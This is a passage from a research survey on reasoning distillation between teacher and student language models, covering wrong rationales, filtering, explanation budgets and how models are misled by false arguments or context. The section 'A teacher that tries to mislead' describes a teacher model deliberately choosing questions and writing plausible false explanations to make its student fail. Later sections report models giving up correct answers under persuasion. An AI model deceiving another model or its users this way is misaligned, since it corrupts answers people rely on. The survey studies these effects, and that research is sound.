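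Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content has little effect. The collapse to 2.7% is an obvious exception, which a rough calculation helps to explain. When 70% of digits are replaced at random, the correct digit still appears about 37% of the time, because 30% are left alone and about 7% are replaced with themselves by chance. Each wrong digit appears only about 7% of the time, so a student that fits this data perfectly still ranks the correct digit first. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the student learns that arithmetic doesn't matter. The calculation is approximate because the damage also affects the earlier digits from which the student has to work out the correct one.

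In October 2026, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* reported a similar result with traces for 3,000 mathematics prompts. Training on incorrect traces produced most of the gain that training on correct ones did. Students trained on either kind had nearly the same average scores on tests of general reasoning, science and coding.

### Weak teachers with wrong answers

In the weak-to-strong experiments of Yuan and colleagues, where the student is the stronger model, the teachers' traces contained natural mistakes instead of artificial ones. Their measure of success compares the trained student with the same student after reinforcement learning:

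$$\mathrm{RGR}=\frac{S-W}{R-W}$$

In the reasoning gap recovered (RGR) measure, S is the student's score after training on the teacher's traces, W is the weak teacher's own score, and R is the student's score after reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter student that scored 79.0 with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher recovered 94% of the gap.

This figure has become the headline result, but it comes only from traces with correct final answers. Without that filter, the student scored 71.2 and recovered 58%. Trained only on traces with wrong answers, it scored 70.2 and recovered 53%. The wrong traces still raised its score by 10 points from the original 60.2, about half the gain from correct ones. For a student with 32 billion parameters and a teacher with 14 billion, the difference nearly disappeared. The student's score rose from 60.4 to 83.2 with wrong traces and to 83.8 with correct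 ones.

Training the 7-billion-parameter student on all the traces of a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher lowered the student's score from 60.2 to 52.0, but training it on only the teacher's correct traces raised the score to 69.2. The RGR for training on all the traces is still 41%, because the formula measures gains from the teacher's score of 32.2, not from the student's original score.

The way the teacher reasoned also mattered. On the same benchmark, the student of the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, which had been trained with reinforcement learning, scored 71.2, while the student of a 32-billion-parameter teacher without that training scored 67.2. In one case, the weak teacher set out a problem well but made numerical errors. The student kept the layout and corrected the numbers, and its response grew from 307 tokens to 984.

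### Traces from the wrong problem

Some experiments keep the correct answer and damage only the reasoning before it. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The teacher was not a language model but A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly expands the cell n with the lowest value of

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

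where g is the distance already traveled and h is an estimate of the distance left. Each training example contained a maze, a list of the cells A* had considered, and a correct path. In the swapped version, the list came from a different maze.

Each model had about 380 million parameters and trained on 500,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of test mazes for which each model found a valid path. Branching mazes have no loops. Scattered mazes have walls in random places, and caves are open spaces carved by a random walk.

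| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct lists | Swapped lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | Branching | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Branching | Caves | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Scattered | Scattered | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Scattered | Caves | 62.1 | 95.4 |

A model trained on branching mazes without lists scored only 10.0% on them, so the lists helped a great deal, even when they described the wrong maze. Perhaps writing extra tokens, whatever they are, gives the model more computation before it chooses a path.

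Valmeekam and colleagues used a smaller training set to test swapping only some of the lists. As the share of swapped lists grew, accuracy fell and then recovered. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness in the traces. This is a problem for ordinary distillation, because a fallible teacher produces a mixture of good and bad rationales, and in this experiment mixtures did worse than uniformly irrelevant rationales.

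Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar test on questions about a text. A program wrote two-step traces that named the type of question and then the relevant fact. In the incorrect version, both steps were wrong but the answer was right. The questions came from CoTemp QA (events that overlap in time), MARCO (real search queries) and bAbI (simple reasoning puzzles). The scores are accuracy in percent.

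| Dataset | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama 8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3 1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

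Incorrect traces did better than correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and worse in four. But in five of the seven, correct traces were worse than no traces, so there was no benefit for errors to reduce. Correct traces helped most clearly for Qwen on MARCO, where incorrect traces gave about three quarters of the same benefit.

One CoTemp question asks where else Morus Hasratyan worked while he was employed by Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. Llama 1B, trained on incorrect traces, gives his work for a Royal Air Force college in 1959 as the fact needed to answer. It then gives the correct answer, the History Museum of Armenia. The student has learned to write an irrelevant fact and then answer from the question and the passage.

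### Errors the student can correct

These experiments don't show that the correctness of a rationale is unimportant, partly because many of the students already had the skills that the faulty traces displayed. Qwen2.5-32B could solve 84.8% of the problems in MATH500, a standard benchmark, before Li, Cao and colleagues trained it. It mainly learned from the correct traces to work for longer, and its average answer on AIME 2024 grew from 825 tokens to 15,902. A trace with a wrong sum can still demonstrate how to check a result or try another method, and a student that knows arithmetic can do the sum itself.

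A student model can't recognize a mistake in a rationale if it lacks the relevant fact or method. For example, if its training data never mentioned Sam Harris, it has no information that contradicts a rationale calling him a Hindu. Similarly, a student that can't calculate areas won't detect the error when a teacher adds the sides of Jesse's room to find its area.

The kind of error also matters. Random errors leave the right step as the most common one, as in the calculation about digits, but a misconception produces the same wrong step repeatedly and can make it the most common. Suppose a teacher writes "+" between the two lengths in 60% of area problems and "×" in the rest. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the student gives "+" a probability of 0.6, so the student's most likely next token is wrong. Checking final answers against a key would catch most of these errors, because the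 wrong operation usually gives a wrong number, but it would miss a false fact that leads to the right answer.

None of these experiments deliberately repeated the same false fact or method throughout the training data for a student that didn't already know it was wrong. Doing so would test more directly whether the correctness of rationales matters. In the maze and question-answering experiments, the final answers were also always right, so the student had correct answers to learn from however bad the reasoning was.

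### Accurate answers with unreliable reasoning

Accuracy is also too narrow a measure if someone will rely on the student's reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audited distillation for medical questions and found that the distilled model had better accuracy but made more errors in every kind of reasoning step. The audit sorted steps by purpose, such as ruling out an option, revising an earlier claim or stating a medical fact. For most kinds of step, the error rate rose by 15.6 to 20.4 percentage points. It rose even more in steps that propose or weigh a diagnosis, where a doctor would most need the reasoning to be right. A second audit that hid the correct answer from the checker supported the overall finding.

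Mazes allow an exact version of this check. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a program that replays a model's list of cells and rejects it if, for example, a step enters a wall or jumps to a cell that isn't adjacent. The models trained on swapped lists had learned to write lists that didn't match the maze they were solving, and they never wrote a valid one, even when they found the right path.

Clean training data did not guarantee sound reasoning either. One model was trained on 50,000 branching mazes, all with correct lists. On new mazes of the same difficulty, 87.9% of its correct paths came with a valid list, but on the hardest mazes only 51.8% did. For the model trained on scattered mazes, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths raised accuracy on new scattered mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid list fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

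If such a student later becomes a teacher, filtering by final answer will pass most of its bad reasoning on to the next student. Checking each step could prevent this in mazes, where a program can decide whether a step is legal. No program can do this for ordinary prose, so developers have to use people or other models as checkers.

### Teachers that review one another

*Learning from Committee* has teacher models check each other's rationales. Li, Ji and colleagues used three teachers from different companies, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral-8x7B, to train a Llama 2 student with 7 billion parameters. The student first attempts the training questions, and each teacher writes a rationale for the ones the student gets wrong. The other two teachers are given the correct answer and score the rationale. A rationale enters the training data if its average score is at least 4.

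The next table compares the student's accuracy, in percent, with and without this review. The last column shows the result with the single teacher that worked best for each dataset. LogiQA contains logic questions from China's civil service examination.

| Dataset | Three teachers, reviewed | Three teachers, not reviewed | Best single teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.2 | 29.7 | 30.7 |
| SVAMP | 59.5 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
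| StrategyQA | 67.7 | 56.5 | 62.7 |
| LogiQA | 36.3 | 29.6 | 32.7 |

The review added between 6.6 and 11.2 points. Without it, training on rationales from three teachers worked less well than training on those from the best single teacher on three of the four datasets, perhaps because the differences between the rationales made it harder for the student to learn. The gain was largest on StrategyQA, where the answers are yes or no and a bad rationale is most likely to pass an ordinary filter. The review also improved results in arithmetic, where Li, Ji and colleagues had expected a smaller effect, so it may select for clarity as well as correctness. A comparison with an equally small set of randomly chosen rationales would help separate the benefit of the review from that of having fewer, more uniform examples.

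Reviewers can only catch errors they recognize. If all three models learned the same false claim from the internet, they would presumably approve it.

### Tying the answer to the rationale

*SCOTT* addresses the rationale about Harris in two ways. The first is to make the teacher write reasons that actually support the answer. In a sample of 100 rationales that GPT-3 had written for StrategyQA, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that 37% did not justify the answer. They therefore give their own teacher the correct answer a* and compare its predictions with those it makes when given a wrong answer a′. The teacher picks the token t with the highest value of

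$$\log P(t\mid q,a^*)+\log\frac{P(t\mid q,a^*)}{P(t\mid q,a')}$$

where q is the question, and both probabilities also depend on the teacher's instructions and the text so far. The first term favors fluent text. The second favors words that become more plausible because of the correct answer.

Suppose the teacher is about to describe Harris. Given the answer "no", it assigns "Hindu" a probability of 0.30 and "atheist" 0.20, so it would normally write "Hindu". Given the answer "yes", it assigns "Hindu" 0.40 and "atheist" 0.02. The combined score is −1.49 for "Hindu" and 0.69 for "atheist", so the teacher now writes "atheist", as it did in the real example. In a sample of 100 StrategyQA rationales, annotators judged that 63% supported the answer with this method, up from 48%.

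The second part trains the student to follow the rationale. A student can often guess the answer from the question alone and ignore the reasons it has just written. To discourage this, the teacher also writes a rationale r′ for a wrong answer, and the student has to give that wrong answer when it reads r′. The loss for this task counts only the tokens of the wrong answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counterfactual}}=-\sum_{t_i\in a'}\log P(t_i\mid q,r',t_{<i})$$

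Training adds this loss to the usual one for correct rationales, and a tag marks which task the student has. The same question now has two possible answers, so the student must use the rationale to determine which one to give.

With T5 students of 3 billion parameters, training with SCOTT made answers easier to predict from the rationales on four datasets and left accuracy about the same. Students trained on human-written rationales were slightly more accurate but relied little on the rationales. Replacing half the tokens in their rationales at random lowered their accuracy by as little as 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA. Students trained with SCOTT lost more accuracy when their rationales were damaged and gained more when the teacher supplied better ones.

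Consistent reasoning doesn't make a rationale true, but it can make a false one easier to detect. If a student model's rationale wrongly states that Harris is a Hindu, and its answer follows from that rationale, it will answer that he worships Shiva. Checking the answer against an answer key can then reveal the mistake, which a second error in reasoning could have hidden by producing the correct answer.

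### Learning from marked mistakes

Wrong rationales can also be useful if they are marked as wrong. In *Learning from Committee*, the teachers receive the student's failed attempt along with the correct answer, and explain what went wrong. If the student wrote "11 + 15 = 26" for the area of Jesse's floor, the feedback might be that this adds two sides, but area requires multiplication. The student then trains to produce this feedback with its failed attempt as input. The loss doesn't reward the student for writing the attempt again, whereas ordinary training on unmarked wrong traces does.

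Li, Ji and colleagues combine the two kinds of training with a weight α:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feedback}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

Some feedback helped on all four datasets, but the best weight for it (α) varied. Accuracy peaked at an α of 0.25 on GSM8K and LogiQA and 0.75 on SVAMP and StrategyQA, then fell at higher weights.

Newer methods fit the correction more closely to the student. REDIST, the method in *Beyond the Answer*, edits the student's drafts and then uses a frozen model matched to the student to choose between the original and edited versions. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) first checks how often the student fails a question and whether its wrong answers agree. A student that answers 165 every time for Jesse's carpet probably has one specific misconception, that the carpet she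 already owns doesn't count, and the teacher's correction should target it. If its answers vary between attempts, such as 26, 41, 149 and 176, the student probably has no stable method, so the teacher writes out a structured solution instead. The method then chooses among several candidate corrections, preferring one that branches off from the student's reasoning at a point the student can readily reach.

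## What happens when the student reads an explanation while answering?

A teacher can also help without training the student, by giving it an explanation to read as it answers. In the founding study of this arrangement, Saha and colleagues (2023) investigated whether such help works and when it is worth giving.

The prompt shows each model four to eight worked examples of the task. Without help, the student writes its own explanation and then its answer. When the teacher helps, its explanation replaces the student's, and the student writes only the answer. Because each explanation uses resources, the teacher may explain only a set share of the test questions, called its budget.

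The models were two sizes of Flan-T5 (a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions) and three sizes of Meta's LLaMA. The table shows the student's accuracy in percent when it used explanations from only one source, either itself, the teacher, or the people who wrote them for the dataset.

| Task | Student | Teacher | Own | Teacher's | People's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL | 58.5 | 63.0 | 82.0 |
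| StrategyQA | Flan-T5-XL | Flan-T5-Large | 68.1 | 61.9 | 87.8 |
| StrategyQA | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | 61.1 | 69.4 | 81.2 |
| StrategyQA | LLaMA 65B | LLaMA 7B | 77.6 | 69.1 | 92.9 |
| CommonSenseQA | Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL | 84.8 | 89.7 | 95.4 |
| GSM8K | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | 9.6 | 12.3 | 21.1 |

Explanations from the larger model raised the student's accuracy, while those from the smaller model lowered it. When the teacher picked questions at random, the effect grew fairly steadily with the share of questions explained. Flan-T5-Large's accuracy rose from 58.5% with no explanations to 63.0% with an explanation for every question.

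On StrategyQA, swapping which LLaMA model wrote the explanation and which read it made almost no difference. Both arrangements scored about 69%, halfway between the two models' scores alone. Finding the relevant facts and drawing the conclusion seem to matter about equally here, and the teacher can do only the first for the student. Explanations written by people show how much room the student had to improve, but those people knew the right answers, so a model teacher that doesn't know them can't be expected to do as well.

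### Choosing which questions to explain

A student that already has the right answer gains nothing from an explanation and may lose the answer. Saha and colleagues therefore have the teacher estimate the expected utility of each explanation:

$$\hat U=\hat c_{\text{post}}-\hat c_{\text{pre}}$$

Here ĉ_post is the teacher's estimate of the probability that the student answers correctly after reading the explanation, and ĉ_pre is its estimate without one. To make these estimates, the teacher first sees a few examples of the student's answers with and without an explanation. It then answers the new question as if it were the student. The teacher ranks all the questions by utility and explains as many as the budget allows, starting with the highest.

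The three questions below come from the study, with invented probabilities.

| Question | Correct answer | Without explanation | With explanation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would someone with back pain enjoy picking strawberries? | No | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.50 |
| Could a snowy owl survive in the Sonoran? | No | 0.85 | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| Can a computer be programmed entirely in Boolean algebra? | Yes | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.30 |

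The teacher explains the strawberry question first, then the owl question if it can explain two. A teacher that looked only for questions where the student was unsure would pick the Boolean algebra question second, and the student would probably get one fewer question right. When Saha and colleagues tested this simpler rule at a 20% budget, Flan-T5-Large reached 64.2% on StrategyQA, compared with 67.8% using expected utility.

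The next table shows the same student's results as the budget grows. Flan-T5-XL is the teacher in every row except the last, which uses the explanations written by people.

| How the teacher chooses questions | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.5 | 60.4 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| Expected utility, with answer key | 58.5 | 67.8 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 63.0 |
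| Expected utility, without answer key | 58.5 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| Expected utility, people's explanations | 58.5 | 72.3 | 77.7 | 81.5 | 82.1 | 81.4 |

With an answer key, accuracy peaks at 71% when the teacher explains 40% of the questions. Explaining the last fifth of the questions lowers it from about 70% to 63%. Because this overall drop of 6.9 points comes from only a fifth of the questions, accuracy on those questions fell by about 34 points. Saha and colleagues attribute the drop to the teacher's errors. The last row supports this explanation, since people's explanations of the last fifth lower the student's accuracy by less than a point.

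The student's 71% is higher than the teacher's own 68.1% on StrategyQA, but the teacher used the answer key to predict which explanations would push the student towards the right answer. Some information from the key therefore reached the student through the choice of which questions to explain, even though no explanation stated an answer. Without the key, the teacher has to treat its own answers as correct, and most of the advantage disappears.

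The key matters less when the teacher is better. When LLaMA 65B taught LLaMA 7B with a 20% budget, the result was 66.2% without the key, 66.5% with it, and 62.3% with random choice.

### Explanations written for a particular student

The same study tested whether the teacher, LLaMA 65B, could adapt its explanations to the student, LLaMA 7B. The teacher's prompt contained only explanations that had previously changed the student's answer from wrong to right. The teacher then wrote shorter and simpler explanations. For example, when asked whether the drug Narcan would have prevented Amy Winehouse's death, the teacher originally described Winehouse as a British singer who died of alcohol poisoning in 2011, and Narcan as a brand name for naloxone, which treats opioid overdoses. The student answered yes. The adapted explanation stated only that Narcan reverses opioid overdoses and that Winehouse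 died of alcohol poisoning, and the student correctly answered no.

The evidence that this works in general is weak. At a 20% budget, LLaMA 7B scored 2.4 points higher with adapted explanations, but the p-value was 0.09, so chance could fairly easily produce a difference this large.

Adapting an explanation to what changes the student's answer may also reward false explanations. One question was whether Planned Parenthood can tell your university that you have herpes. The student correctly answered no after reading the adapted explanation that the organization has no access to your medical records, which can't be right for a clinic's own patients.

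### Help that carries over to the next question

Explanations might also prepare the student for questions that the teacher never explains. In each of five rounds, Saha and colleagues added two questions with LLaMA 65B's explanations to LLaMA 7B's prompt. The student's accuracy on new StrategyQA questions rose from about 55% after the first round to 61.6% after the fifth. It scored 57.9% with examples that had no explanations and 53.9% with examples that it had explained itself. With the usual examples written by people, it scored 61.1%, so the teacher's explanations were a good substitute. The student benefits only while the examples stay in its prompt.

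Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *AI Assistants Overassist* and found that help with one problem did not reliably improve the student's accuracy on a related one. Their student, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, worked on 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. The teachers, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, received its reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once. The student later got a related problem, with the earlier problem and the teacher's help in its prompt. Its accuracy with this context was 2 points lower in mathematics, 4 points lower in debugging and 4 points higher in brain teasers than without it.

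This may be because the teachers mostly gave the solution away. On debugging problems, the student gained more when it had to answer immediately after the interruption than when it could continue reasoning. Presumably it could copy the fix, and further reasoning only gave it a chance to make a mistake. One example also shows less of a pattern than the ten in LLaMA 7B's prompt.

Reading a good start to a solution doesn't seem to take students far beyond their own level either. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) took problems that a student solved at most once in eight attempts and started its reasoning with 20% to 80% of a stronger model's trace. No student solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics problems that were hard for all ten students. Students solved up to 35% of their individual sets of hard problems, but on average nearly a fifth of the partial traces already contained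 the answer. Part of a competition solution can leave the student several hard steps, whereas a StrategyQA explanation supplies the facts and leaves one easy inference.

### Teachers that help too often

In the experiment by Teo and colleagues, the teachers interrupted 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98% of the problems the student would have solved alone. Overall, 25.5% of the interruptions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5.4% turned a right answer into a wrong one.

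Whether this is a good trade depends on the student. Let p be the share of questions it gets right alone, r the share of its wrong answers that help corrects, and f the share of its right answers that help spoils. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta=(1-p)\,r-p\,f$$

The student got 43% right on its own. If the teachers interrupted right and wrong attempts equally often, their help corrected about 45% of the wrong answers (r) and made about 13% of the right ones wrong (f), for a gain of 20 points. At the same rates, a student that was right 90% of the time would lose about 7 points. The rates would surely differ for a better student, but the calculation shows why constant help suits weak students best.

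In a second condition, the teachers saw the student's complete reasoning and whether its answer was correct. They interrupted fewer than 3% of the successful attempts, and only 1.2% of interruptions turned a right answer into a wrong one. Like the expected-utility results with an answer key, this shows what good timing could achieve, but outside a test a teacher rarely knows whether the student's answer is correct.

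### A teacher that tries to mislead

Saha and colleagues also tested what a teacher could do if its goal were to make the student fail. They ran two versions of the experiment on StrategyQA, with Flan-T5-XL teaching Flan-T5-Large. The questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Teacher | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanations, lowest utility first | 58.5 | 53.0 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 53.4 | 62.5 |
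| Ordinary explanations, highest utility first | 58.5 | 67.8 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 63.0 |
| False explanations, highest utility first | 58.5 | 67.0 | 69.9 | 68.7 | 66.7 | 62.7 |

In the first version, the teacher wrote its explanations as usual, but its choice of which questions to explain was enough to reduce the student's accuracy to chance. With a 100% budget, the teacher explained every question, so it had no choice to make, and the student did about as well as with a helpful teacher.

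This teacher relied on examples of how the student responded with and without help, and almost certainly on the answer key. Saha and colleagues don't say that it had the key, but their results are consistent with it. Explaining every question raised the student's accuracy by 4.5 points. With the key, explaining only the best 80% raised it by 11.4 points, so explaining only the worst fifth should lower it by about 7 points, to near 52%. Without the key, explaining the best 80% produced the entire gain, so explaining the worst fifth should have no effect. The reported accuracy after explaining the worst fifth was 53.0%, close to the prediction for a teacher with the key.

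For the second version, the researchers edited a few human explanations by hand so that each was plausible but false and supported the wrong answer. In one, strawberries grow high on a tree, so picking them sounds fine for someone with a bad back. The teacher saw these examples and wrote similar explanations for new questions. It needed no special knowledge of the student to write them, but the order of the questions still came from the helpful ranking, which used the answer key.

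With false explanations, the student scored between 0.2 and 3.2 points lower than with ordinary ones, but still higher than with no explanations at all. This is a poor test of deception, because the questions with the highest utility are mostly those the student would get wrong anyway, so a false explanation can do little harm there. Even when the teacher explained every question, the student did almost exactly as well with false explanations as with ordinary ones, probably because a small model from 2022 was bad at writing falsehoods that mislead the student. A competent deceiver would target the questions where false explanations could do the most harm, and Saha and colleagues did not test this.

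### How often newer models give up a right answer

Newer models write much better arguments for wrong answers. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) told seven models to argue for wrong options on 2,052 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Each model then answered the same questions in a new session. Whenever it was right, it read one of its own arguments for a wrong option, without being told who wrote it, and answered again. In a variation, the researchers told the model that it had written the argument in an earlier session. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that the models dropped.

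| Model | Anonymous argument | Argument labeled as its own |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 30.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5 | 20.3 |

Larger models in the Qwen family gave way less often, but a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave way about twice as often as a Qwen model with 9 billion. The length of the argument, from one sentence to ten, made little difference on average, but the subject made a large one. Averaged over the models, students gave way 20.9% of the time in elementary mathematics and 80.8% of the time on moral disputes. A student can recalculate 11 × 15 − 16 whatever the argument claims, but it can't check the answer to a moral question this way.

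The models that are hardest to mislead also tend to be the best at misleading others, which is a danger for a weak student. When Nikeghbal and colleagues picked the most effective wrong argument for each question, 24.4% came from GPT-5.1 and 3.7% from Llama-3.1-8B, though the Llama model had also refused to write 41% of its arguments. The selected arguments moved Qwen3.5-9B off its correct answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 45.8% for arguments it wrote itself. Part of that increase comes from the selection method, which used the reactions of the same seven models. But a misleading teacher could choose its arguments the same way if it could try them on the student first.

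All seven models ran with their reasoning modes off, and none was shown an argument for the right answer, as a judge in a debate would be. Still, other kinds of misleading text have similar effects. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models false context for questions they had answered correctly without any, and they switched to the answer it suggested 75% of the time. True context that didn't apply to the question misled them 29% of the time, although one unusually susceptible model raised that average. In the problem about Jesse's carpet, such context might be that the floor measures 165 square feet.

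In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave GPT-5.1 false news passages about real events. On 1,827 questions about events from 2020 to early 2024, it gave the passage's false answer 42.7% of the time. Without a passage, it had answered 78% of the questions correctly. Even if it gave the false answer to every question it had originally missed, it must also have switched to the false answer on at least 26% of those it had answered correctly. On events after its training data ended, about which it had almost no information, it gave the false answer 92% of the time. This case is closer to that of a student that reads a stronger teacher's explanation because it lacks the facts.

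A wrong suggestion can lower the student's accuracy even when the student also has all the evidence it needs. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models complete, correct evidence together with a confident wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 16.1 points for a Nemotron model and 2.0 for gpt-oss. When the prompt insisted on the wrong answer, accuracy for gpt-oss fell by 12.6 points. It declined to answer in about half of its new failures and adopted the suggestion in fewer than a third, so counting only the adopted wrong answers would miss many of the failures.

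### What reduces the harm

Telling a model to check what it reads can make it give more false answers. One of Lai and Huang's prompts asked models to judge whether the passage was reliable and then either answer from it or decline. On the older events, the prompt raised GPT-5.1's rate of false answers from 42.7% to 74.8%, and raised the rate for o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, from 33.9% to 87.0%. It also made the models decline more often when the passage was true, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%.

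The problem was that the prompt made the passage the main source, ahead of the model's own knowledge. In a separate comparison on 902 recent questions, giving the passage priority without any check raised the rate of false answers, and adding the check lowered it again in all five models. A different prompt put the model's own knowledge first and included a warning that passages might mislead. On the older events, it restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the right answers lost with the checking prompt, and it changed accuracy on true passages by less than a point.

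That is good advice for a model that can already answer most of the questions correctly. If a weak student follows a rule that favors its own answers, it will reject good explanations along with bad ones. It needs to decide for each question whether to rely on the explanation, and a trained gate is meant to make that decision.

A prompt can at least make the disagreement explicit. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, prompt the model to state the answer the document implies, then its own answer, then whether the two conflict. If they do, the model identifies the claim responsible, checks it against established facts and chooses an answer. For Jesse's carpet, the document's answer might be 165 and the student's 149. The claim responsible is that she needs to cover the whole floor, but according to the question, she already owns 16 square feet of carpet.

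They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,250 questions with altered documents:

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer using the document | 63.0 |
| Reason step by step | 63.7 |
| Override the document if it conflicts with established facts | 73.5 |
| State both answers and isolate the conflict | 78.1 |

A single sentence about conflicts gave most of the benefit. The longer procedure helped most with swapped names and direct contradictions, and had no clear advantage with changed dates or distracting evidence. Gemini had also written the alterations, which may have made them unusually effective against it. Three Claude models started between 76% and 79% and gained only 2 to 5 points from the longer procedure, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered their scores.

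More reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will resist misleading text. In *VisualTrust* (2026), false on-screen captions turned 23% to 53% of models' correct answers about videos into wrong ones. The reasoning traces show that when a misled model noticed that the video contradicted the caption, it explained the contradiction away in 86% of cases, for example by deciding that it had misidentified an object. Reasoning may work better against irrelevant text. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), such text lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.1 points with reasoning off and by at most 0.6 with it on.

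Models can also lose track of the question. Li and Goyal interrupted models partway through problems they could solve and inserted reasoning from a different problem. On mathematics problems that all 15 models could solve, they recovered 74.9% of the time on average. The model with the best mathematics scores recovered only 33.4% of the time, while one of the smallest, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, recovered 98.4%. Keeping the opening paragraph, where models usually restate the question, raised recovery above 83.5% for all but two models. Reinforcement learning also raised recovery, by 15 to 29 points in two small students. Li and Goyal suggest that reinforcement learning helps because it exposes a model to its own failed attempts and rewards it for recovering, which fine-tuning on correct solutions doesn't do.

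Developers can train a student to resist misleading arguments, but the choice of examples matters. Each training example in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) pairs a question with a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, and the desired response names the rhetorical tactic and keeps the correct answer. If every example ends this way, a student could learn to reject all arguments, including a good teacher's. Such a student would still score well on a test that counts only how often it abandons right answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, warn that a single rate for changed answers has the opposite problem, because it combines corrections with cases where the model gives up a right answer.

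*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) deals with both problems. Its training data rewards the model for refuting wrong arguments when it was right and for accepting correct ones when it was wrong, and its tests measure the two separately.

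## How can a student weigh outside rationales against its own evidence?

A trained gate can weigh each rationale separately, unlike a fixed instruction in a prompt. The most developed example is the adaptive rationale guidance network (ARG), a fake-news detector that Hu and colleagues built around GPT-3.5 and BERT.

### A poor judge with useful reasons

Hu and colleagues tested models on two news datasets, Weibo21 in Chinese and GossipCop in English, and measured performance as macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for real and fake items. GPT-3.5 scored 0.725 in Chinese and 0.702 in English with the best of four prompting methods. BERT, fine-tuned on several thousand labeled items, scored 0.753 and 0.765. GPT-3.5 was therefore the stronger model only in general knowledge and analysis.

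GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its scores don't show how a current model would compare with BERT. The design is still instructive for any pair in which one model has broader knowledge but the other makes more accurate judgments.

Hu and colleagues sorted 1,000 of GPT-3.5's rationales by perspective. Most discussed the writing or common sense. For a post warning that nearly all of the year's cherries had maggots, GPT-3.5 cited an urgent tone that seemed meant to spread panic. Only 17% of the Chinese rationales and 24% of the English ones discussed facts, and GPT-3.5's verdicts were least accurate in those cases. For example, it accepted a false report about a new marriage age on the mistaken premise that Chinese law already let people marry at 18. Hu and colleagues therefore requested only two rationales per item, one about the writing and one about common sense.

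GPT-3.5 often made good observations but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, it classified a fake post about leaked photos of an athlete's surgery as real. When it was asked about specific perspectives, its answers included the observations that such photos don't normally become public and that the emotional language was meant to attract readers. Given these reasons as input, the small model classified the post as fake.

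### Inside the gate

ARG encodes the news and the rationales with separate BERT networks, which produce features X and R, each with one vector per token. The two rationales go through separate branches with the same design. The branch for the rationale about writing, marked t, works as follows.

The first step is cross-attention, the kind of lookup that GrayKD also uses:

$$\mathrm{CA}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q'K'^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V'$$

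Q′, K′ and V′ are learned transformations of the inputs, and d is the length of the vectors. Each token in Q receives a weighted average of the values in V. ARG does this in both directions and averages over the tokens:

$$f_{t\to x}=\mathrm{AvgPool}\left(\mathrm{CA}(R_t,X,X)\right),\qquad f_{x\to t}=\mathrm{AvgPool}\left(\mathrm{CA}(X,R_t,R_t)\right)$$

The first vector contains news features selected using the rationale. If the rationale mentions an urgent tone, this vector might emphasize the words "Don't buy cherries anymore". The second vector contains the rationale features most relevant to the news.

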